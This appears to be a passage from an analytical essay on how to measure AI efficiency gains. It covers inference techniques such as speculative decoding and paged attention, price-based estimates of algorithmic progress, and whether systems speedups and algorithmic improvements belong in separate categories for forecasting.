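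IntuitionLabs' *GPU Inference Performance* (2026) describes continuous batching, which keeps the batch full by admitting a new request as soon as another one ends. Suppose a batch contains three requests that need 100 tokens each and one that needs 1,000. If the software waits for the whole batch to finish before admitting new requests, it runs 1,000 steps and produces 1,300 tokens, although it had room for 4,000.

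Paged attention reduces wasted memory. A simple server reserves cache space for the longest answer it allows, because the length of each answer is unknown in advance. If that limit is 8,000 tokens, the 64 GB left over in the example has room for 61 requests. Paged attention instead allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, so about 240 requests fit if the average length is 2,000 tokens.

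### Speculative decoding: more operations in less time

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units in another way. A large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one, because it reads its parameters only once for all of them. Let p(x) be the probability that the large model assigns to token x, and q(x) the probability that a small draft model assigns to it.

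1. The small model writes a few draft tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all of them in a single pass and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software goes through the drafts in order and accepts each with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts every draft, the large model's pass also supplies one extra token.

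The output has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone. The chance that the software drafts and accepts token x is q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)), which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). If p(x) is larger, replacements after a rejection add the missing p(x) − q(x). The total is p(x) in both cases.

For example, suppose the large model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The software accepts a drafted "cat" three times out of four, so "cat" appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It accepts every drafted "dog" and replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog", so "dog" appears with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

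The gain in speed depends on how often the drafts are right. If the software accepts each of k drafts with probability a, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With four drafts and a = 0.8, that is 3.36 tokens. The large model has to process five tokens to get them. If the small model is a twentieth of its size, drafting adds the equivalent of another 0.2, so each finished token costs 5.2 / 3.36, or 1.55 times the usual operations. But the time per token falls to 1.2 / 3.36, or 36% of what it was, because a pass over five tokens takes about as long as a pass over one. The answer arrives 2.8 times as fast.

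Speculative decoding is faster than ordinary decoding only while the arithmetic units are partly idle. On a server whose batches already keep them busy, the extra operations would make it slower.

### The residual method in *The Price of Progress*

*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* says the effects of advances such as speculative decoding, continuous batching and paged attention are hard to measure directly, partly because they involve many requests and several chips at once. It proposes using prices instead. If providers of open models compete, their prices should follow their costs.

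Hans Gundlach, whose experiments on older models and analysis of the speedrun appear in earlier sections, also led the main study of this kind. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used archived web pages to collect the lowest price per token for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. Their largest sample, for the science test GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

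log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a constant score, and e^(−β₂) is the factor by which it falls each year.

The main results include only models on the price-performance frontier, excluding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. On this frontier, the price of a given score fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME).

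Two more steps lead to the figure for algorithms. The first restricts the sample to open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve. Providers can't charge much more than their costs for such a model, so falling profit margins should explain less of the fall in price. The second divides by the fall in hardware prices. For GPQA Diamond,

4.60 / 1.43 ≈ 3.22× a year

with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The mathematics test gives 3.28×, with an interval from 1.36 to 7.89. Gundlach and colleagues call the remainder algorithmic progress.

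The divisor is slightly too large because it is based on hardware costs falling by 30% a year. The underlying trend is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5× and 3.6×.

The choice of models matters much more. When the regression includes all open models instead of only those on the frontier, the hardware-adjusted figure is 1.86× for mathematics and 0.85× for GPQA Diamond, so efficiency on that science test fell slightly after the hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the 3× rate applies to the cheapest good models rather than to open models in general.

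The correction for competition is also uncertain. Restricting the frontier to open models lowers the rate only slightly on GPQA Diamond, from 5.3× to 4.6×, but cuts it from 11.7× to 4.7× in mathematics. If competition explained both drops, it would have to affect the same market very differently depending on the test. Each of these samples has 30 to 53 prices, so chance could explain some of the difference.

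### Why two rates of 3× a year don't confirm each other

*The Price of Progress* defines algorithmic progress in inference as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but its calculation does not remove the effect of better serving software. Suppose a provider triples its output per chip with fuller batches and speculative decoding, and competition forces it to cut its price by two thirds. The residual method records a 3× gain, although the model now needs more operations per token.

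The usual estimate for training, also about 3× a year, comes from operation counts and excludes all such speedups. It can also include gains that don't lower the cost of inference. An optimiser like Muon halves the operations needed to train a model, but the finished model costs the same to run because its size hasn't changed. Developers can also trade training efficiency against inference efficiency. Training Qwen3-1.7B took slightly more operations than training GPT-3, but generating each token takes about a hundredth as many.

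*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools both kinds of estimate, giving the price remainder half the weight and three other measures a sixth each. The pooled rate therefore rises when providers improve their serving software, even though most of the other measures would not change.

The comparison with energy use also supports the estimate of 3× a year less than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They describe their figure as similar to a measured 3.1× gain in the energy efficiency of AI models on fixed hardware, but that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, which works out to about 1.8× a year.

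The hardware correction introduces error because it uses peak speed per dollar, while decoding depends on memory. According to Wing, low-precision speed grew at least 56× from the A100 to NVIDIA's Rubin chips, while memory speed grew 11×. If memory speed per dollar rose more slowly than peak speed per dollar, the correction removes too much and understates the remaining gain. A newer index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, suggests the opposite for recent chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. These are totals for all chips sold, not figures per dollar, so they can't be used to correct the 3×.

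### Software gains on an unchanged chip

Running new software on the same chip is a more direct way to measure serving gains. MLPerf Inference, the counterpart of the training contest described earlier, measures how fast systems run trained models. On one reasoning benchmark in its v6.0 round, NVIDIA's GB300 systems produced 2.77 times as many tokens per chip as in their first results six months earlier. This figure comes from the analyst Steve McDowell, as reported by the software company Nutanix. He attributes almost all of the gain to software.

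A gain of 2.77× in half a year is nearly as large as the whole yearly remainder in *The Price of Progress*. Extrapolating it to 7.7× a year would be wrong, because the first results came from a new chip for which engineers had had little time to write software, and the early improvements on a new chip are usually the easiest. The figure also covers only one benchmark, and NVIDIA had a strong incentive to tune its software for it. Still, the gain shows that serving software can improve fast enough to explain much of a fall in price.

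The size of a gain depends on the baseline in inference as much as in training. The 107-fold gain for the audio model in the first section was measured against a very simple implementation, whereas NVIDIA's first GB300 results already used batching and specialised kernels.

Independent tests now track serving software more often than MLPerf, which runs twice a year. In *InferenceMAX*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) describe an open benchmark that compares chips by output, speed for each user and cost per million tokens. They contrast yearly gains from new hardware with software that improves continuously in between. A later article by SemiAnalysis adds tests with long, multi-step conversations. In these, the KV cache can outgrow the chip's fast memory, and performance then depends on how efficiently the software moves it elsewhere. Tests with texts of fixed length don't capture this and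 mostly measure the chip and its kernels. A kernel that doubles output in a fixed-length test may therefore do much less for someone who uses a model as an agent.

### Why price series disagree

Estimates of the yearly fall in price range from almost nothing to 900×:

| Series | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 9–900× |
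| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark, frontier models | 2024–2025 | 5–12× |
| The same, open models | As above, after dividing by hardware | 2024–2025 | About 3× |
| Epoch AI, per question | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13× |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | List price per token, all models | 2025–2026 | 1.7× |
| Zhu, same models | List price per token of models already on sale | 2025–2026 | 1.07× |

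Estimates of how fast prices fall differ partly because some use the price per token, which ignores how many tokens a model needs. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, so the price per token can fall while the price per answer rises. Epoch AI found drops of more than 10× in the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* also counts the tokens used, and gives this as one reason for its lower rates.

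The rate of price decline also depends on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31× a year in the highest group and 1.7× in the lowest. Epoch AI's newer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives an average fall of 47% a quarter across five benchmarks, or 13× a year. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75× and 4.7× a year.

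The report's best-known example comes from the fast early phase. According to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell by a factor of about 80 a year, six times the average rate. One explanation in the report is a scarcity premium, which a company can charge for a new ability until competitors offer it too. If so, some of the early fall in price reflects lost profit rather than technical progress.

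*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest rates, based on 21,024 list prices. Zhu estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks, then regressed log price per token on capability and month. At constant capability, prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or 1.7×, with a 95% interval from 1.1× to 2.4×. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while the faster series follow the cheapest models. This difference explains only part of the gap, because the lowest price among models of above-median capability also fell by just 1.6× a year.

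Leaked test questions may make all of these price declines look faster than they were. If questions end up in the training text, newer models score higher without being more capable, and their prices seem low for their ability. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs of leakage. Removing those six lowered the rate from 2.1× to 1.4× a year under one method of handling measurement error, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

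Zhu also calculated a price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. Every interval included zero, so the data did not establish any fall. This is weak evidence against a 13× decline because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months, and the series includes only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data.

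According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark has meanwhile risen 3× to 18× a year, because the best models are larger and write more tokens.

### Distillation as the main cause

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts the 3× remainder but explains it differently, attributing most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers use their output to train better small models, which then reach scores that once required a bigger, more expensive model.

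A commenter objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain. Small models became much better when developers first distilled them from larger ones, but since then they should have improved only as fast as those larger models. For instance, the gap between two generations of Google's small Flash models is presumably about the same as the gap between the Pro models they are distilled from.

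Byrnes replied with an example in which performance is held constant. One developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils the better Opus 4.5 into a model with 40 billion that gets the same score. The larger model needs 2.5 times as many operations per token, although both were distilled by the same method. The commenter mostly accepted this, but added that training on a teacher's written reasoning might count as an algorithmic improvement instead of a data improvement. Byrnes has the better argument, because the objection compares small models with large ones from the same date, while the price studies compare models with the same score.

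The price data fit his account fairly well. Better serving software should make most models cheaper, including those already on sale, but Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell only 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came when new models entered the market, and many of these were small. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini account for 64% of the largest monthly fall, and GPT-4.1 nano and mini for almost all of the third largest. The much slower fall at low scores also supports his account, since faster kernels would have made weak models cheaper too.

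This evidence is still indirect. Companies rarely change a model's price after release, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case among the proprietary models in their data. A company that halves its serving costs may keep the difference until its next model comes out, and the saving will then look like a property of the new model. We also can't tell from a low price how a developer trained a small model. Longer training, better text or a mixture-of-experts design could also have made it good for its size.

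*The Price of Progress* counts distillation as algorithmic progress, along with better data and mixture-of-experts models. That fits its definition, because a smaller model needs fewer operations per answer. But if Byrnes is right, small models will keep getting cheaper only while someone keeps paying for better large ones. Better serving software doesn't depend on better large models, and could keep lowering prices until the chips approach their limits.

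## One category or two: the arguments

Inference prices combine every kind of saving in one number, while most studies of training count only operations. The arguments for putting systems speedups and algorithmic change in one category are based on what a capability costs and on how developers design models, kernels and chips. Those for keeping them separate are based on how the gains behave over time.

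### The cost argument

The best-known measure that combines the two categories is the "compute multiplier" in Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. It covers both better model designs and more efficient ways of running the same model on its chips. In Amodei's example, a 2× multiplier lets a developer solve 40% of a set of coding tasks with a $5 million model instead of a $10 million one. He writes that every leading company often finds multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes finds one of about 2×, and once in a while finds one of about 10×.

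The reasoning behind such a measure can be set out in steps:

1. A measure of AI efficiency should track what it costs to reach a given capability.
2. Halving the operations and doubling the utilisation lower that cost equally.
3. Changes that lower the cost equally belong in one category.
4. So algorithmic changes and systems speedups belong in one category.

Premise 2 follows from the cost identity, and it also holds for a developer who doesn't want to save money. Amodei observes that companies spend their savings on smarter models. On a fixed budget, doubling utilisation doubles the operations a developer can run, which raises effective compute as much as halving the operations needed would.

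Premise 3 includes more than most people would want. A cloud provider that halves its prices also halves the cost of a training run, but few people would call a discount technical progress. Amodei accepts part of this consequence, since he says new generations of hardware have the same effect as his other multipliers. Measuring chip-hours on a fixed chip instead of money would leave out both hardware improvements and price changes. Algorithmic changes and systems speedups would still share a category, but membership would no longer depend on how much money a change saves.

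Premise 1 is more doubtful, because people also want to know how much further the cost can fall. Raising utilisation from 40% to 80% halves the bill but leaves at most another 1.25× to gain that way, whereas there is no known limit to further gains from reducing the number of operations.

The merged rate is still the right one for some questions. Amodei used it to judge whether DeepSeek-V3 had been surprisingly cheap to train. At 4× a year, a model should cost about a quarter as much to train as an equally good one from a year earlier. He thought DeepSeek-V3 was also about 2× behind the leading American models on the scaling curve, so even an eightfold lower cost would have been on trend. The $6 million that DeepSeek reported reflects every kind of saving, so it has to be compared with a trend that does too.

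### The co-design argument

1. Developers design models, kernels and chips to suit one another.
2. The gain from each part therefore depends on the others.
3. A part whose gain depends on the others has no value of its own.
4. So nobody can report algorithmic gains and systems gains as separate quantities.

There is good evidence for premise 1. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes progress as increasingly a matter of optimising the model, its number formats and the memory system together. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) combines a scaling law for loss with the limit that memory or arithmetic places on speed. It uses these to find the architectures with the best trade-off between accuracy and response time on a given device, and the best model can differ between chips with different limits.

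Amodei's account of DeepSeek-V3 also shows that the two categories are hard to separate in practice. He attributes the model's low cost mostly to "engineering efficiency", and names better management of the KV cache and a mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek took further than others had. But mixture of experts is an algorithmic change by the same-function test, and so is latent attention, which is presumably the cache improvement he means.

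*Learning to Formulate* (2026) supports premise 2 with a simulation. It tuned the software for a half-billion-parameter model together with the design of a very small chip, choosing among options in 27 fields. Tuning both gave gains that tuning either alone did not. In another of the paper's tests, optimising one side and then the other found no gains, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. That test assumed that the resources a program used did not depend on the chip, so a bigger chip could not help until the software changed.

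The argument fails at premise 3. Researchers can measure a gain that depends on other parts by testing the combinations, and *Learning to Formulate* does this by comparing software-only, hardware-only and joint tuning. The Shapley rule can then divide the joint gain. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used that rule to divide progress in image classification among algorithms, compute and data. A defender of co-design can reply that the division is a convention, since it changes with how the parts are grouped. That is true, but it only requires the analyst to state the convention.

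Much of the evidence also concerns the border between kernels and chips, rather than the one between systems speedups and algorithms. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to optimise their software again for every new chip, which makes hardware progress hard to separate from optimisation. If so, that is a reason to merge systems speedups with hardware, but little reason to merge them with algorithms. Another commenter similarly argues that the new training data for reinforcement learning would have been useless without the new method. But if such dependence were enough to merge two categories, data, algorithms, kernels and chips would all belong in one. The Chinchilla correction, however, doesn't depend on any particular kernel or chip. Co-design is a good reason to have a mixed class for cases like grouped-query attention and 4-bit training,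 but a weak reason to give up the distinction everywhere.

### Byrnes's five categories

Steven Byrnes, who wrote that essay in February 2026, thinks two categories are too few:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser, training settings | Large for the Transformer; probably under 10× for everything since 2018 |
| Longer texts | Latent attention; YaRN, a method for adapting a model trained on short texts to long ones | Probably very important, but no figure |
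| Optimisations | FlashAttention, parallelism, number formats, speculative decoding | Perhaps 20× over a careless start, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, filtering, distillation | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that "efficiency" does not describe | Learning from human feedback, long reasoning, images, tools | Not a multiplier |

Grouped-query attention, the hardest case to place in a two-way split, fits in the separate class for longer texts. Byrnes added this class only when he revised the essay. He also raised his guess for the core algorithm from 3–5× to 10× in that revision, after commenters listed inventions he had left out. The new guess combines roughly 3× for mixture of experts, up to 1.5× for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for newer tricks, which multiply to 9×.

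The last row is open to objection. According to one commenter, methods such as reinforcement learning do save compute, because a small model trained with them can match a larger model trained without them. Epoch AI lists estimates that put the saving at roughly 10× for early reasoning models on two benchmarks, and at 5× to 30× for typical single improvements in post-training. Byrnes answered that he did not mean to play these methods down and had only wanted to know whether they explain the yearly rates that people quote for training.

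### What the 4× a year includes

One of those rates is Amodei's guess of "maybe ~4x/year". That would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, far more than Byrnes can find in his first category. He concludes that many of Amodei's multipliers must be optimisations, perhaps along with some data and long-text methods. Because optimisations have a ceiling, he suspects Amodei counts some gains twice.

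Commenters replied that Amodei had given a current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes reworded his text but kept most of the objection. He argues that if "every once in a while" means three times, the 10× multipliers alone make 1,000×, so Amodei must believe the total gain over seven years is at least 3,000×. That still averages 3.1× a year.

The commenters have the better reading. Amodei cites a rate of 1.68× a year from a 2020 paper by his team, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. He then says that progress has probably sped up a lot since, and guesses that the rate is now 4×. If the yearly rate rose steadily from 1.68× to 4× over seven years, the total gain would be about 790×. Amodei's multiplier also includes new hardware. If cheaper hardware contributes 1.3× of the present 4×, the total gain from software would be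 about 310×. Byrnes's guesses for GPT-2, which leave out hardware, multiply to 100×. Both totals rest on guesses, and they could differ threefold without any double counting.

Byrnes doubts the assumption of a steady rise because the easiest improvements should have come first. Commenters suggest that more researchers, and perhaps help from AI, could have outweighed this. To reach a minimum of 3,000×, Byrnes in turn assumes that large multipliers combine without overlap. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was only about a third of the product of the individual gains.

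A merged category can also hide why an estimate rose. The 1.68× counts only operations, while the 4× may include systems speedups and hardware. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change of definition, and Amodei's essay doesn't give the breakdown of the 4× that a reader would need to check this.

### The ceiling argument

1. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, and a number needs at least one bit.
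2. So systems speedups can add only a limited factor to a long trend.
3. Algorithmic changes have no such limit.
4. Gains that must stop and gains that can continue belong in different categories.
5. So systems speedups and algorithmic changes belong in different categories.

A run at 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision would be 2.5× faster at perfect utilisation. Going from 16 bits to one would give at most another 16×, if speed doubled each time the number of bits halved. Together, these limits allow a 40× speedup, and no usable system would come near that. Byrnes therefore rejects the idea that optimisations could give 10× after two years, 100× after four and 1,000× after six.

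One objection to premise 2 is that new chips keep reopening the gap. FlashAttention-2 reached 35% of an H100's peak speed, so that chip gave engineers a chance to double the speed of attention again. *Attn-QAT* (2026) describes a more recent case. Slow exponentials mask the advantage of 4-bit arithmetic in attention on the B200, but the B300 computes them twice as fast. This let the paper's kernel, which mixes 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, run up to 1.74 times as fast on the B300 as FlashAttention-4 in 16-bit.

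This objection shows that engineers will always have more work to do, but it does not remove the ceiling on utilisation. If utilisation halves with each new chip and engineers double it again each time, they can report a combined gain of 32× after five chips, although utilisation is back where it started. All the growth in useful speed over that time comes from the chips' peak speed. The objection therefore does not refute premise 2, which is about how much such gains contribute to a trend.

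Premise 3 is less secure, because algorithms can have limits too. For example, any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case for n items, which is 8,530 for a list of 1,000. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most 8,977 for a list of that length, so no later comparison-based method can reduce the worst case by more than about 5%.

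Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training a language model. Gundlach expects that narrow contests like the NanoGPT speedrun will eventually run out of improvements, as Rubik's cube contests do. But he thinks the operations and text needed for training could fall by several more orders of magnitude first, especially if researchers are free to change the architecture more radically. Past gains don't show how much improvement remains. If Byrnes is right that the core algorithm has improved by less than 10× since the Transformer, its gains over that period look about as modest as those from systems speedups.

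Anyone with a published utilisation figure can calculate how much room is left for systems speedups, but no such calculation exists for algorithmic improvements. This difference in knowledge justifies forecasting the two separately, but it does not show that algorithmic gains are unlimited.

### The durability argument

1. A systems speedup depends on the details of a chip or cluster.
2. When the hardware changes, the speedup shrinks or disappears.
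3. An algorithmic change keeps its value on new hardware.
4. A total should not mix gains that last with gains that lapse.
5. So systems speedups and algorithmic changes need separate totals.

A speedup may not carry over even between chips of the same generation. NVIDIA sells both consumer and data-centre chips under the name Blackwell, but *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels written for the consumer version cannot make full use of the data-centre version, which has a separate on-chip memory for the results of matrix multiplications. Updating a kernel with the new chip's instructions is not always enough. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) simulated FlashAttention-3 with this change on a B200 and found that FlashAttention-4 still performed better, because the B200 is better suited to larger blocks of work and looser coupling between the steps. The simulation has been checked only roughly against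 published speeds.

One objection to premise 2 is that an idea often remains useful after the program that implements it becomes obsolete. Shah and colleagues attribute FlashAttention-2's poor performance on the H100 partly to missing instructions and, more fundamentally, to a design that didn't let different units of the chip work at the same time. They fixed both problems but kept the method of computing attention in blocks. Even a kernel written for a single chip can contain a portable idea. In their B200 kernel, Stashuk and colleagues save one number per row in the forward pass so that the backward pass can scale each row once in advance instead of repeatedly in its main loop. This technique isn't specific to the B200.

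Algorithmic changes can also stop being useful, which counts against premise 3. LSTM developers used to apply dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to stop it from memorising a small collection of text. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs on a large web collection, the loss improved after they turned dropout off. Other techniques work only at one model size. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

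Algorithmic gains are lost when the model or the data change, while systems gains are lost when the chips change, which is easier to foresee because chips change on a fairly regular schedule. But gains within each category vary widely in how well they carry over to other settings. Muon spread from the speedrun to very large models, but some of the speedrun's other tricks will probably never be used there. For a single invention, the chip, model size and kind of data that the gain depends on are more useful to know than its category.

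### The enabling argument

Gundlach's estimates of the direct savings from systems work are small, about 1.1× in the speedrun since 2024 and roughly 2× in the years before. This raises the question of why companies invest so much in it. Gundlach's answer is that much of the work is "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing". Moving data limits how large a model can be, and memory for the KV cache limits how much text it can handle. Together with the finding that some algorithms save more at larger scale, this gives an argument about credit:

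1. Systems work makes larger training runs possible.
2. Some algorithmic changes save more operations in larger runs.
3. Studies that count operations record the extra saving as algorithmic progress.
4. So the algorithmic total includes gains that depended on systems work.

Premise 2 rests mainly on the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted can show how the accounts then look. Suppose that better parallelism allows a Transformer run with 10 times as many operations as before. To keep up, an LSTM would need

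10^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ 24

times as many. Effective compute, measured in LSTM operations, therefore rises 24-fold. An analyst would record 10× as growth in compute and 2.4× as algorithmic progress. Systems work would get nothing, because utilisation need not have changed. (At the size of current runs, this relies on extending the curves far beyond the experiments.)

One can dispute premise 1, since money and chips also make larger runs possible. A developer can't train a frontier model with excellent software and only 100 chips, or with 10,000 chips and no way to connect them, so neither the software nor the chips deserve all the credit. Models of AI progress often leave out the software's contribution. *AI software progress*, a page that collects Epoch AI's work, lists an essay by the economist Phil Trammell on why parallelisation technology is a missing parameter in models of an intelligence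 explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised a statistical objection to premise 3, pointing out that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues includes models of different sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the study's formula should in principle find no progress. The commenter added that, in practice, date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. The formula also has no separate term for a gain that grows with size.

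The enabling argument is, if anything, a reason to add a third figure rather than to merge the categories. That figure would be the largest run that the available software can handle, which neither the operation saving nor the utilisation measures. The argument also means that the two existing figures do not show each team's share of the credit, because a laboratory's measured algorithmic progress might also slow if it cut its systems work.

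### The split depends on the question

These arguments disagree partly because they answer different questions. The purpose-relative view makes that its starting point:

1. People measure efficiency gains in order to answer a question.
2. Different questions hold different things fixed.
3. A useful split keeps apart the gains that behave differently when those things stay fixed.
4. So no single split is right for every question.

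| Question | What stays fixed | What to combine | What to keep apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: what will this capability cost next year? | The capability | Operation savings, systems speedups, chip speed and chip prices | Nothing |
| Chip shortage: what can the chips in hand do? | The number and type of chips | Operation savings and systems speedups that work on those chips | New hardware |
| Long forecast: how long can the gains continue? | Nothing for long | Only gains with similar limits | Operation savings, utilisation and hardware; within operation savings, those that grow with scale |

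Amodei's merged multiplier is the right one to use for a budget, provided that it counts every kind of saving exactly once. It predicts the cost of a given capability, not a company's total spending, which Amodei expects to rise because developers use every saving to build something better.

In a chip shortage, it makes sense to group systems speedups and algorithmic change in one software category, separate from hardware. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If DeepSeek raised utilisation on them from 20% to 40%, it would gain as much as from buying another 50,000. The type of chip also matters. The H20, one of the models in that reported stock, is by Amodei's account less efficient for training and more efficient for generating text, and none of these chips has 4-bit arithmetic units. Someone planning for a long shortage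 also needs to know current utilisation, which determines how much further it can rise. Amodei denies that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, so the case doesn't show that shortages cause such gains.

Long-term forecasts need the finest split, because the ceiling matters more each year and scale-dependent savings grow only while training runs keep getting larger. Gundlach adds a practical reason for tracking operations separately from time. As speedrun times shrink, kernel startup and data loading take up a growing share of the total, so time becomes a worse measure of how well the method learns.

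A critic could say that this view lets everyone choose the split that suits them. The objection has some merit, because people reuse figures for questions they weren't meant to answer. Amodei offered his 4× in an essay about export controls, and Byrnes worries that forecasters have since built such rates into their predictions. The remedy is to publish the operations, utilisation, chip and price separately. Nobody can recover these parts from a single merged rate, but a reader who only wants the cost can calculate it from them.

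## What the choice does to forecasts

Forecasters multiply yearly rates of progress over many years, so small errors in a rate compound. The choice of category can lead a forecaster to project a systems speedup past its limit, or to count it twice, under both hardware and algorithms.

### A rate of 1.35× a year and its limits

Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model, which estimates when AI might transform the economy, is one of the few forecasting models that give systems speedups their own rate. Its "hardware specialization" factor covers parallelism, memory optimisation, smaller number formats and similar adaptations to AI work. Each simulation draws a yearly rate for this factor from a distribution with a median of 0.10 orders of magnitude (1.26×) and a mean of 0.13 (1.35×). Both figures come from an internal poll rather than from measurements.

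The model treats this gain as hardware. It raises the number of operations that a budget can buy, and a separate factor for algorithmic progress, with a median of about 2.3× a year, then converts those operations into effective compute. Specialization can add at most 250×, a limit that Epoch AI based on past gains from chips designed for AI. At 1.35× a year, reaching it would take about 18 years. (The published formula takes the larger of the accumulated gain and 250×, which would grant the full 250× at once. This is presumably a misprint, since the text calls 250× a cap.)

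A limit of 250× allows for redesigned chips, so it is far too high for better software on existing ones. Suppose a run starts at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and systems speedups continue at 1.35× a year. The time needed to reach a total gain of G is

years = ln G / ln 1.35

Perfect utilisation would give a 2.5× gain, which would take 3.1 years. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could multiply that by 4 if speed rose in proportion, for a total gain of 10× after 7.7 years.

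| Years from now | No limit | Utilisation only | Utilisation and 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 5 | 4.5× | 2.5× | 4.5× |
| 8 | 11× | 2.5× | 10× |
| 10 | 20× | 2.5× | 10× |
| 15 | 90× | 2.5× | 10× |

Both limits are generous. If engineers could reach 60% utilisation and get another 2× from smaller formats, the total would be 3×, and a rate of 1.35× would use it up in under four years. Progress would also probably slow down before reaching a limit. Epoch AI's model has a formula for this, which it applies to algorithmic progress:

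gain = G × (1 − e^(−v / G))

Here v is the gain without any limit. With G = 10, the formula gives 3.6× after five years and 8.7× after ten.

The rate of 1.35× a year is doubtful for large runs. It implies a 2.5× gain over the three years since 2023, but Meta's Llama 4 run delivered about the same share of the H100's 16-bit peak as Llama 3.1 had a year earlier, even though it used 8-bit numbers. Two runs by one company are weak evidence, but they don't support a steady rise.

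### The same gain under two headings

Suppose that each year the combined peak speed of a developer's chips triples, systems speedups contribute another factor of 1.3, and better methods halve the operations needed. Effective compute then grows by 3 × 1.3 × 2, or 7.8× a year, and by about 29,000× over five years.

Now suppose the forecaster takes an "algorithmic" rate of 2.6× from a source that already included the systems speedups. The product becomes 3 × 1.3 × 2.6, or 10.1× a year, and the five-year total becomes about 107,000×, which is too high by a factor of 1.3⁵, or 3.7.

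If effective compute grows 7.8× a year, overstating it by a factor of 3.7 makes forecast dates less than eight months too early, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The error matters more for estimates of what caused the progress, because it raises the contribution of algorithms over five years from 32× to 119×.

The opposite mistake, leaving systems speedups out of both factors, makes the five-year total 3.7 times too low.

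### What forecasting models count as software

Whether a model contains either mistake depends on its definition of software progress, and definitions differ. Epoch AI leaves utilisation out of its definition and attributes compute savings to algorithms, data quality and training techniques. Its 2026 essay on software progress also keeps gains in inference separate from the training rates it quotes.

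*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes two earlier models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both multiply software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, and in both, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. In such models, systems speedups belong in the software factor only if training compute is defined as the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, rather than as operations performed.

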